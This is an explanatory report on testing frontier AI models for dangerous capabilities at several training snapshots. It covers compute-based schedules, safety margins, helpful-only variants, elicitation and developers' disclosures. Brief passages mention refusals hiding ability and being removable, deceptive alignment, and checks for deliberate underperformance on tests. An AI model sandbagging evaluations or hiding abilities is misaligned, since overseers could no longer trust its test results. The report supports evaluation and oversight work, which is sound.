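# Testing AI models for catastrophic-risk capabilities at several points during training

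## Training runs, snapshots and the abilities being tested

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers of a power grid. The simplest approach is to run one round of tests on the finished model, shortly before release. Some developers now also test versions of the model saved at several points during training and compare the scores.

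A single round of testing measures a model's ability at one point in training, while several rounds also show how that ability is changing. Suppose the finished model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer has decided that 50% would call for stronger protections. Whether 40% is reassuring depends on the earlier results. If two earlier versions solved 10% and 25%, ability was still climbing when training stopped, and a longer run or a slightly larger successor could well pass 50%. If they solved 41% and 39%, the later training did little for hacking, at least as far as this test can detect. Testing during training also gives earlier warning, because a developer that sees the 25% result in the middle of a run can start work on the protections before the model is ready for release.

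### What happens in a training run

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn input text into output text. Training changes the parameters in a long series of small steps. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in text from web pages and other sources. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word a little more likely. Most of a model's knowledge of chemistry or computer networks comes from this stage.

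A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Two further kinds of training turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For Claude Opus 4.6, the feedback came from both people and AI models, according to the *System Card* (2026) on testing and safeguards that its developer, Anthropic, published with the model.

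The developer can copy the model's parameters to storage at any point during training, and engineers do so routinely because a hardware failure could otherwise wipe out the whole run. Each copy, called a snapshot (many engineers say "checkpoint"), is a complete working model that testers can question and trainers can keep training. Trainers can also split a run into branches by resuming from the same snapshot in different ways. For example, they may train one branch to refuse harmful requests but not another. Late in the run there may be several release candidates, which are snapshots that the developer might deploy.

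The scores of successive snapshots on the same test form a trajectory. Because training runs can branch, a later snapshot is not always a continuation of an earlier one, and it is not always stronger. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, received an early version of Anthropic's Model 3. According to the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than Claude Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3 that Anthropic later released.

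### Why ability can rise, fall or become hidden

Reinforcement learning can add to the abilities a model gains in pretraining. Anthropic used it to teach Claude 3.7 Sonnet "extended thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, this is most useful for mathematics, complex analysis and other problems with many steps. Snapshots taken just before and just after that training may hold much the same facts, but the later one could still be far better at planning an attack on a computer network.

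A model can also lose ability during training, since all its skills share the same parameters. A training step that improves its programming may slightly damage its recall of virology, and the damage remains unless later training examples exercise virology. With both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic observed that some snapshots did better on tests about weapons and others on tests about cyberattacks or autonomous work. A trade-off between skills would produce that pattern, though chance variation in the scores would also produce some of it.

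A model's score can also drop while its ability remains. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and on most tests a refusal counts as a failure, even though the model may still have the knowledge to answer. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) raised this worry in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They expected tests at the end of a long development process to reveal little about the underlying pretrained model, especially after fine-tuning for safety. The hidden ability matters because refusals are easier to remove than knowledge. A user may find a prompt that gets round them, and a thief with a copy of the parameters can train them away.

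Developers therefore make a helpful-only model, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, and use it to measure ability. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused the tasks, which it would have done whether or not it had the skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the helpful-only version did not refuse but still fell well short of running a campaign autonomously. That result, unlike the refusal, is evidence that the model lacked the skill.

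The label "helpful-only" covers slightly different things. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic described helpful-only snapshots as models with the safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the helpful-only variant in the influence-campaign test had "reduced safety training". If such a variant still refuses some requests, its score will understate its ability.

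### Thresholds, and the tests that stand in for them

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

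OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of ability in each area. "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" ability could open new ones. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it.

These thresholds describe what could happen in the world, which no one can test directly, so developers look for an easier task that any model above the threshold could do. They use it as a rule-out test, in which a low score is evidence that the model is below the threshold. For example, a model that fails at research tasks lasting a few hours cannot replace a junior AI researcher. But a model may pass these tasks and still be unable to do the job, so a high score does not show that it is above the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 approached or passed most of the scores that Anthropic had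 set in advance for ruling out its threshold on automated AI research. The company then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering post.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine and textbooks. In an uplift trial, one group plans a laboratory procedure with the model, a comparable group plans it without, and graders score both sets of plans. Anthropic found some uplift in trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks that stood in for weapons work. Developers also collect estimates of uplift. In results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the reports participants produced with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for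 Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who did the work unaided.

All of these scores depend on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better, with no change to its parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods beyond prompting that make tests less likely to understate ability, including helpful-only versions, access to tools and small modifications to a model's internals. If testers switch to a better prompt halfway through a training run, the trajectory of scores can rise just as it would if the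 model had improved.

Repeated attempts have their own measure. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a hacking task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) of about 65%. Pass@10 is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, while pass@1 is closer to the odds for someone who loses a month of laboratory work with each failed attempt.

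Averages over a set of tasks are harder to interpret. If a model solves half of the tasks one time in five and can never solve the rest, its pass@1 is again 10%, but its pass@10 is only about 45%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it can never solve. Two snapshots can therefore have the same score at one value of k and very different scores at another, so a trajectory is meaningful only if k stays fixed.

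### The three risk areas

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, political strategy and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Developers' formal lists are shorter, and three areas recur in them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research.

OpenAI arrived at exactly these three areas by asking whether each risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It now handles persuasion, which was on its 2023 list, outside the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is organized around the same three areas. Google's list is a little wider. Its tests of *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

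The first two areas concern people who misuse a model, and some earlier test results there are alarming. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. Automated AI research poses a different danger. The work itself is harmless, but a model that could do it might speed up the development of models that are stronger in every area, leaving too little time to prepare safeguards.

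It is also the hardest of the three to assess. By September 2026 Anthropic was asking whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development, and its internal measures showed no doubling for Claude Opus 5.5. METR later estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, for a newer internal model. Mowshowitz, who reports that estimate, thinks Anthropic had no basis for confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below that threshold.

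### Where the idea came from

Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that a developer test weaker models before a large run and try to forecast what the large model would be able to do. During the run, the developer could repeat the tests for extreme risks "at regular intervals". The phrase doesn't specify whether to measure those intervals in weeks, stages of training, or effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms).

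If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned run or pause one under way, find out why the ability appeared, and then change the training methods or settle for a smaller model. To make a pause less disruptive, the paper advises developers to keep other projects ready for the idle computers and to avoid firm promises to customers about release dates.

The paper acknowledges that forecasts from weaker models can fail, because some abilities appear only at larger scale and others get worse before they get better as models grow. This is a good argument for the second half of the paper's sequence, testing snapshots of the large model, since in such cases those snapshots are the first models in which anyone could observe the ability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly recommends testing at several checkpoints during and after training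 and fine-tuning, and again after deployment.

In February 2025 Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including helpful-only versions, and called this a new approach compared with its previous releases. One reason was to learn how abilities related to catastrophic risk had developed over the training run. Another was to use early snapshots to adapt the tests to extended thinking, a new feature, before the final round. By July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 described testing multiple snapshots as the company's general practice.

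OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Testing only the finished model would be too late to meet this requirement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes evaluations at each stage, from research through internal use to release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

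## When in a training run to test

Engineers may save hundreds of snapshots during a run, far more than anyone could test in full. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, notes that automated tests are fairly quick, while uplift trials and expert probing take much longer. Developers therefore need rules for when to test. A rule may be based on the computation used so far, the time since the last test, the stage of training, or who is about to get access to the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA address when or how often to test.

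### Effective compute

The earliest rules schedule tests by the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. A very large run takes about 1e26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The rules space tests by multiples of computation because models tend to improve by similar amounts each time it doubles. Going from 1e26 to 2e26 operations tends to improve a model about as much as going from 2e26 to 4e26.

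A raw count of training operations doesn't reflect improvements in method, since a developer with better data or a better algorithm gets a stronger model from the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for these improvements. The developer plots how performance grows with compute under a fixed baseline method, then finds the point on that curve that matches the new model's performance. If a model trained with 2e26 operations performs as well as the baseline method would at 6e26, its effective compute is 6e26. Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so in an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a threefold increase in each makes a ninefold increase in effective compute.

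When to test depends on which measure of performance the developer tracks. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) suggested cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. This loss is easy to compute at any point in a run, but because it averages over all kinds of text, it can improve smoothly while one dangerous skill improves suddenly. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted set of data from fields relevant to the risks, such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure altogether.

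Three companies used increases in effective compute to decide when to test. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to test after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a run, and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

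Suppose the last tested model used 1e26 effective operations and a new run will end at 8e26. The three multiples then give different schedules:

| Interval | Tests due at | Number of tests | Growth from the last of these tests to the end of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 2e26, 4e26 and 8e26 | 3 | none |
| 4x | 4e26 | 1 | 2x |
| 6x | 6e26 | 1 | 1.33x |

In general, if C_last is the effective compute of the last tested model, C_end that of the finished run, and f the interval, the number of tests due is

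floor( log(C_end / C_last) / log f )

where "floor" means rounding down. For a 4x interval, log 8 / log 4 is 1.5, which gives one test. The rounding can matter a lot. If the run stopped at 5.9e26, the 6x rule would require no test at all, and only a separate rule about release would make the developer test the model.

A snapshot taken at 4e26 FLOP is also a poorer guide to capabilities than a finished model trained with that much compute. It has not yet had the fine-tuning that makes its abilities usable, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance may not grow in step with compute mid-run. The company promised to fine-tune such snapshots before testing them.

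### The safety margin

Anthropic paired its 4x testing interval with a safety margin. A model can pass a capability threshold between two tests, so the company aimed for its tests to raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. This sixfold margin had to be larger than the interval because training would continue during testing.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 6e26, so that the alarm level is 1e26, and that the last tested model fell just short of the alarm. The next test comes at 4e26. It raises the alarm, but the run can now grow by only another factor of 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. More generally, if the margin is a factor b, the interval a factor f, and training grows by a factor g before the developer can act on the result, then the developer stays below the threshold only if

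f × g ≤ b

With a 6x margin, testing at 4x intervals leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything that happens after a test begins. Testing at 2x intervals leaves a factor of 3, and testing at 6x intervals leaves no room.

The number of days this leaves for testing depends on the speed of the run. If the run to 8e26 takes 80 days at a constant rate, it reaches 4e26 on day 40 and the threshold on day 60, so the testers have 20 days. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a target of about a month for testing and the decision that follows. At that pace, the decision would come on day 70, ten days after the run crossed the threshold, unless the company had paused training.

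Shorter intervals alone would not fix this. Under a 2x rule, the first test in the same run would begin on day 20, and a month-long test would still be running on day 40, when the second is due. Frequent tests help only if they are fast, which in practice means mostly automated. To allow for this, Anthropic proposed in 2023 to test in stages, starting with a simple multiple-choice test and testing thoroughly only if the model did well on it. It also thought that more dangerous levels of ability might require a test at every doubling.

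The factor g also has to cover the time needed to prepare safeguards, unless the developer is willing to stop training. In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was if the alarm went off before the protections were ready. In the example run, if better protection against theft of the parameters takes two months from day 40, training will end before it is ready. Compute will have doubled since the test, which gives a total factor of 4 × 2 = 8, more than the 6 allowed.

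All of this assumes that someone can predict, before anyone has seen a dangerous model, what a model at one-sixth of the dangerous level would score on a test. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish the 6x margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. It had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. The company judged the danger minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

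The October 2024 version of the policy dropped the 6x figure and asked for informal estimates of how further training would change the results. Under the 2025 version, if a model tested just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This is a reasonable way to use a margin of unknown size, but it depends on someone recognising that the model is close to the threshold, and the fixed margin was meant to make that judgement less critical.

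### Testing by the calendar

A finished model can still become more dangerous as elicitation improves, which often takes very little computation. Anthropic's three-month rule was meant to catch the resulting gains in capability.

The rule lasted about a year. One round of tests finished three days after the deadline, and Anthropic said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A hurried test with weak elicitation may be worse than a late one, because a low score can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

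However, six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, had tested Claude Opus 5 by July, and published results for Opus 5.5 in September. A six-month deadline that reset with each round of tests would never have been reached over that period, so the calendar rule did not require any testing between those releases.

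### Where compute is a poor guide

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the compute rules. Suppose the run to 8e26 operations has finished pretraining, and the developer then uses another 5% of that compute, 4e25 operations, for reinforcement learning. Total compute grows by a factor of 1.05, far below any of the three intervals. But the gain in ability can be large for the amount of compute used (measurements of it belong with the evidence on biology and cyberattacks), and a rule based only on operations would not require a test at any point in this stage.

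A rule based on raw compute can miss a whole generation of models in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI development, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months before GPT-5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more of its effort into training after the pretraining stage, on a smaller model. If this outside estimate of raw operations is right, and GPT-4.5 counts as the last tested model, then C_end / C_last is below 1 and the rule would never have required a test of GPT-5. OpenAI did test GPT-5 before release.

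Effective compute should do better, since it measures performance. If GPT-5 performed like a baseline model trained with ten times the compute of GPT-4.5, the increase would be tenfold however much compute OpenAI had used. But this works only if the developer includes reinforcement learning in the measurement. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Its 2025 definition referred to the performance of a *pretrained* model, and the company planned to track the measure during pretraining. Fine-tuning and better elicitation produce the gains that compute tracks worst, but Anthropic left them to the six-month clock, the least sensitive trigger, because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

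The performance-based version is also somewhat circular, because the developer has to measure ability to decide whether to measure ability. That is acceptable if the first measurement takes little effort. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a preliminary assessment with automated tests, followed by a full assessment only if those tests showed a large enough improvement. The preliminary tests must then be sensitive to the same skills as the full assessment. Frontier Model Forum suggests general tests of reasoning and scientific understanding for comparisons of this kind, but warns that a model can match its predecessor on them and still improve in a narrow, dangerous field.

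### Stages and access

Another option is to test when something about the model or its use changes, instead of relying on compute. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points during the model's life. Developers choose these points and justify their choice. They may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation available to the model in use, or what the model can act on.

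METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) fills in this outline for an imaginary company. The company would run lighter tests:

- at every doubling of effective compute, and after each phase of training that follows pretraining
- before more teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs significant operations inside the company
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

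Under METR's draft, a company would run a full assessment before release and whenever the model's abilities or the conditions of its use changed materially. It would also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant had changed or a stronger model was less than a month from release. METR based the draft mainly on the EU code and does not present it as a recommendation or as enough to make the risks acceptable.

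Changes in access and tools trigger tests because they can make a model more dangerous without any further training. If a developer lets a snapshot run programs on the company's network, the snapshot can carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse the model or find a better way to prompt it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the timing of tests can depend on whether a deployment is reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall parameters that it has published for anyone to download, so it has to run the full tests before publishing them.

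A test after each phase would have caught the reinforcement learning in the example above, a clear improvement on the compute rules, but only at the end of the phase. If a dangerous ability appeared a third of the way through a two-month phase, the developer would learn of it about 40 days later. The benchmark trigger could give earlier warning if someone was running suitable benchmarks during the phase.

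A developer could close more of this gap by counting reinforcement learning compute separately. If the previous model used 1e24 operations for reinforcement learning and the new one will use 3.2e25, the increase is 32-fold, and a 2x rule would require five tests during a stage that adds little to total compute. The EU code allows such a rule, although none of the company intervals described here counts this compute separately. The developer would need separate evidence about how quickly ability grows with reinforcement learning compute, since the margin for pretraining may not apply.

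### What the companies now require of themselves

The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no 2x rule, and the company now ties its evaluations to stages of development. The framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Google DeepMind dropped the 6x figure in February 2025 but kept the reasoning behind the margin. Its tests have an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

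Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in effect from July 2026 sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses but no compute interval for tests. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

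These deadlines push Anthropic to test, since it cannot write a serious analysis without results. But the 30 days start only once the company has made its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for examining a new snapshot. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, so the policy may not contain all of its duties on timing. The company also tests multiple snapshots, which the policy does not require.

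The old numbers were crude, and Anthropic had good reasons to doubt the 6x margin in particular, but the numbers gave outsiders something to check. Because the policy set a deadline, Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had missed it by three days. Under the 2026 version, it could skip every mid-run test without breaking a stated interval.

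## Which snapshots are tested, and in what form

Besides deciding when to test, developers must choose which saved version of the model to test and how to run it. At a given point in training, the model may have versions with and without safety training, and testers can let either one reason at length or make it answer immediately. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a developer makes these choices. It called the procedure "iterative model evaluations" and described it most fully the first time, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

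### The six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic tested six snapshots of this model:

- an early one with minimal fine-tuning
- two helpful-only versions, labelled V1 and V2
- two release candidates, labelled V3.1 and V3.3
- the final model.

The testers generally ran every test on each snapshot. They prioritized later snapshots, which were more likely to resemble the version users would get. Where possible, they ran each snapshot both in standard mode and with extended thinking, so a single test could produce up to twelve sets of results.

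Testing a model both with and without extended thinking is useful because longer reasoning does not always improve its results. Of four sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, extended thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on only one, where the model had to find errors in research protocols. Experts who graded its answers about biological weapons also found that extended thinking often did not seem to help.

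In the automated biology tests, the testers gave the model tools, rewrote their prompts after studying its failures, and used a helpful-only version when they had one. In the hacking tests, they ran both a helpful-only version and the production model, with up to 30 attempts on most tasks.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote up the results, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report. Because the early results showed complicated patterns, the two teams went through several rounds of reporting and criticism instead of the usual one. The final report, which went to the chief executive, the board and others, gave the highest score any version had reached. The public system card mostly gives results for the final model, although its uplift trials used an earlier snapshot.

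### What each kind of snapshot is good for

An early snapshot with little fine-tuning gives a rough idea of what the model learned in pretraining, but its failures are ambiguous. If it fails a fifty-step hacking task, it may lack the necessary knowledge of computer security, or it may have lost track of the task. Its scores are easier to interpret on short questions than on long tasks.

A helpful-only version sometimes scores at least as high as the safety-trained one, as testers might expect. Anthropic found that a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored the release snapshot on two biology tests. One required the model to provide DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA manufacturers' screening, and the other involved analysing pathogens with specialised software.

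However, when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 could work through the steps of acquiring a virus, the final, safety-trained versions did better than the helpful-only ones. The final versions may have had more training of other kinds, or the helpful-only training may have damaged some skill. Either way, a helpful-only score is not a reliable upper limit on what the released model can do.

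Leaving out the helpful-only version can be just as misleading. On a second virus-acquisition task, Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4. Anthropic attributes the drop to not using a helpful-only model for that test. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the newer model knew less virology.

Testers can also combine results from different versions of a model. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of that same task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part and reported a combined pass@5 of 0.635. This is a sensible estimate of what someone who got around the refusals could achieve, but it can't be used to track capability over training because it doesn't measure any single snapshot.

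Of the snapshots taken before the final model, release candidates are the closest to what users will get, including the refusals. Comparing two candidates from the end of the same run can also show whether late changes to fine-tuning affected a dangerous skill. Only the final model's results apply to the released product without further argument, but there may be little time to test it before release.

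### Why the scores are not a simple time series

A trajectory should show the effect of further training with everything else held fixed. The six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ in kind as well as in age, so a line drawn through their scores would mix several effects. Suppose that testers had both a helpful-only and a safety-trained version from two points in a run, and that the four versions got these scores on a weapons test:

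| Version | Early in the run | Late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful-only | 30% | 45% |
| Safety-trained | 28% | 35% |

Ability rose by 15 points, as the helpful-only row shows. Refusals hid 2 points of it early in the run and 10 points late. Now suppose that the testers had only the early helpful-only version and the late safety-trained one. They would see

35 − 30 = (45 − 30) − (45 − 35) = 15 − 10 = 5 points

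and miss two-thirds of the gain. With the opposite pair, the early safety-trained version and the late helpful-only one, they would see a gain of 17 points and overstate it.

Even the full table shows the effect of safety training only if the two versions in each column are otherwise the same. If the late helpful-only version branched off before the last month of reinforcement learning, the gap between 45% and 35% also reflects whatever the other version learned or lost in that month. The cleanest comparison gives two copies of one snapshot the same further training, except that only one is trained to refuse.

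Anthropic's six snapshots allow two better comparisons, each between models of the same kind. One is between the two helpful-only versions, and the other runs from the first release candidate to the second and then to the final model. The training recipe may still have changed between versions. No other snapshot is of the same kind as the early one, so any gain between it and the first helpful-only version could come from more pretraining, from fine-tuning that made existing knowledge usable, or from both.

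Anthropic lists the six snapshots without giving their dates or amounts of compute, or saying which were developed from which. Someone with all the scores would still have to guess how far apart to plot them. Giving priority to later snapshots makes sense for a decision about release, but if testers skip a test on the early snapshot, the trajectory for that skill has no starting point.

### How the procedure changed between 2025 and 2026

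Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described a similar process for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but said "multiple" snapshots instead of giving an exact number. The list no longer included an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning. It now had several safety-trained snapshots of each model, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidates. The safety-trained snapshots could make a better time series than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet set if they came from well-separated points in the training run. The testers still ran both thinking modes where possible and generally repeated all the tests.

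Anthropic also said that it based its decision about safeguards on both the abilities of the release candidates and the trends it had observed during training. The 3.7 Sonnet card, by contrast, had presented such trends mainly as a way to understand how abilities develop.

Opus 4.1 (August 2025) was a smaller step. According to the *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic's policy did not require new tests for it, but the company voluntarily ran automated ones to track the model's abilities.

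Anthropic made a bigger change with Sonnet 4.5, in September, when it ran both thinking modes only on the best-performing snapshots. This saves work, but testers can miss a strong result. Suppose they rank snapshots by their scores in standard mode, where snapshot A gets 40% and snapshot B gets 35%. If they then test only A with extended thinking and it reaches 45%, they never learn that B would have reached 60%. Anthropic does not explain how it picked the best performers, so the size of this risk is unclear. However, it now sampled each snapshot several times on agentic tasks (long tasks in which the model uses tools and acts by itself), where a single attempt can easily go wrong by chance.

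Anthropic kept this arrangement for Opus 4.5 in November but warned that many of the published results on dangerous capabilities came from whichever snapshot had scored highest. Earlier cards had presented the final model's results unless they specified otherwise, which they occasionally did in the notes to charts.

The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 dropped the sentence about thinking modes from its description of the procedure. It also introduced four effort settings and an "adaptive" mode in which the model determines how long to think. Comparing results with and without extended thinking no longer covered all the ways a user could run the model. Testing four effort settings on five snapshots, for example, would take twenty runs of every test. Some selection was probably unavoidable, but outsiders can no longer tell what was selected.

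Another passage in that card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, implies that Anthropic tested at least four snapshots. To look for refusals and deliberate underperformance in the dangerous-capability tests, the company drew 1,000 test transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version.

Anthropic kept the heading "Iterative model evaluations" in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, but moved it from the section on the release decision to the section on training. Testing multiple snapshots was still part of the risk assessment process, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the card.

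By the end of June, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, the heading had become "Model evaluations". Under it, Anthropic briefly explains that snapshots and helpful-only versions exist, and that results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. The section omits the earlier list of types, the statement that testing took place throughout training, and the observation that different snapshots were strong in different areas.

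Other parts of the same card show that Anthropic had not stopped testing during training, though that passage could suggest it had if read alone. The company ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. The card also describes testing several snapshots and using trends during training as Anthropic's general process for assessing catastrophic risks. The Opus 5 card still described this practice a month later. Anthropic left out uplift trials and expert probing for Sonnet 5 because it was weaker than models the company had already assessed.

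As far as the published record shows, the description of the testing has changed more than the practice, though the practice did change in some respects, most clearly in the use of thinking modes for Sonnet 4.5. A statement of what a company does "in general" is weaker evidence than a list of what it did for one model. Readers can check from the 3.7 Sonnet card that the tests included an early snapshot, but they can't from the Sonnet 5 card. With descriptions this general, a future reduction in the number or variety of snapshots could go unnoticed.

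It has also become less clear what "the model" refers to. The default results for Sonnet 5 include safeguards, which can involve separate programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 together, and treats some results for Mythos 5 as applying "by extension" to Fable 5. The *Claude Fable 5* card warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, while Fable 5 has additional programs that detect cyber use. A test with those programs on measures what an ordinary user can get from the product, but a test with them off is more relevant to what someone who has stolen the parameters could do.

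### What other developers disclose

OpenAI was more open about the effect of safety training in its *o1 System Card* (December 2024), which gives many of the catastrophic-risk results for the model both with and without its final safety training. OpenAI ran these tests on a near-final snapshot and several of its other safety tests on the released version. The released version was better at following instructions and formatting requests, but OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. OpenAI also said it had run evaluations throughout training, but the published comparison does not show how scores changed over that time.

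Google says the development team tested Gemini 2.5 throughout training, and people outside that team ran separate "assurance" tests. Its published results on dangerous capabilities are for named models, so a reader can compare Gemini 2.5 with earlier Gemini models but not with earlier snapshots from its own training.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports uplift trials for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but does not compare snapshots from different points in training. xAI's model card for Grok 4 Fast (2025) reports tests on one near-final snapshot. This is a reasonable way to judge a model about to be released if little changes afterwards, but it cannot show whether the model's abilities were still rising.

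| Developer and model | Snapshots tested | Variants | Published results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six, listed by type | Minimal fine-tuning, helpful-only, release candidates, final; two thinking modes | Mostly the final model |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | Several, no exact number | Safety-trained, helpful-only, release candidates | Final model by default; from Opus 4.5, the highest-scoring snapshot on many dangerous-capability tests |
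| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Several | Helpful-only and safeguarded | Highest score on chemical and biological tests; otherwise the final model by default |
| OpenAI, o1 | Near-final for catastrophic-risk tests; others during training | With and without final safety training | Scores for both variants, near the end of training |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Tests throughout training, no exact number | No published comparison across training | Scores for named models |
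| Meta, Llama 3 | No series of snapshots | No published comparison across training | Uplift trials |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | One, near-final | No comparison across training | Scores for that snapshot |

These documents span several years, and the companies may do more than they publish. In them, Anthropic describes the widest range of snapshots, while OpenAI's o1 card shows more clearly how one snapshot's score depends on its safety training. None of the seven rows includes scores on the same test from dated snapshots of one run, which a reader would need to plot how scores changed during training.

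### The missing trajectories

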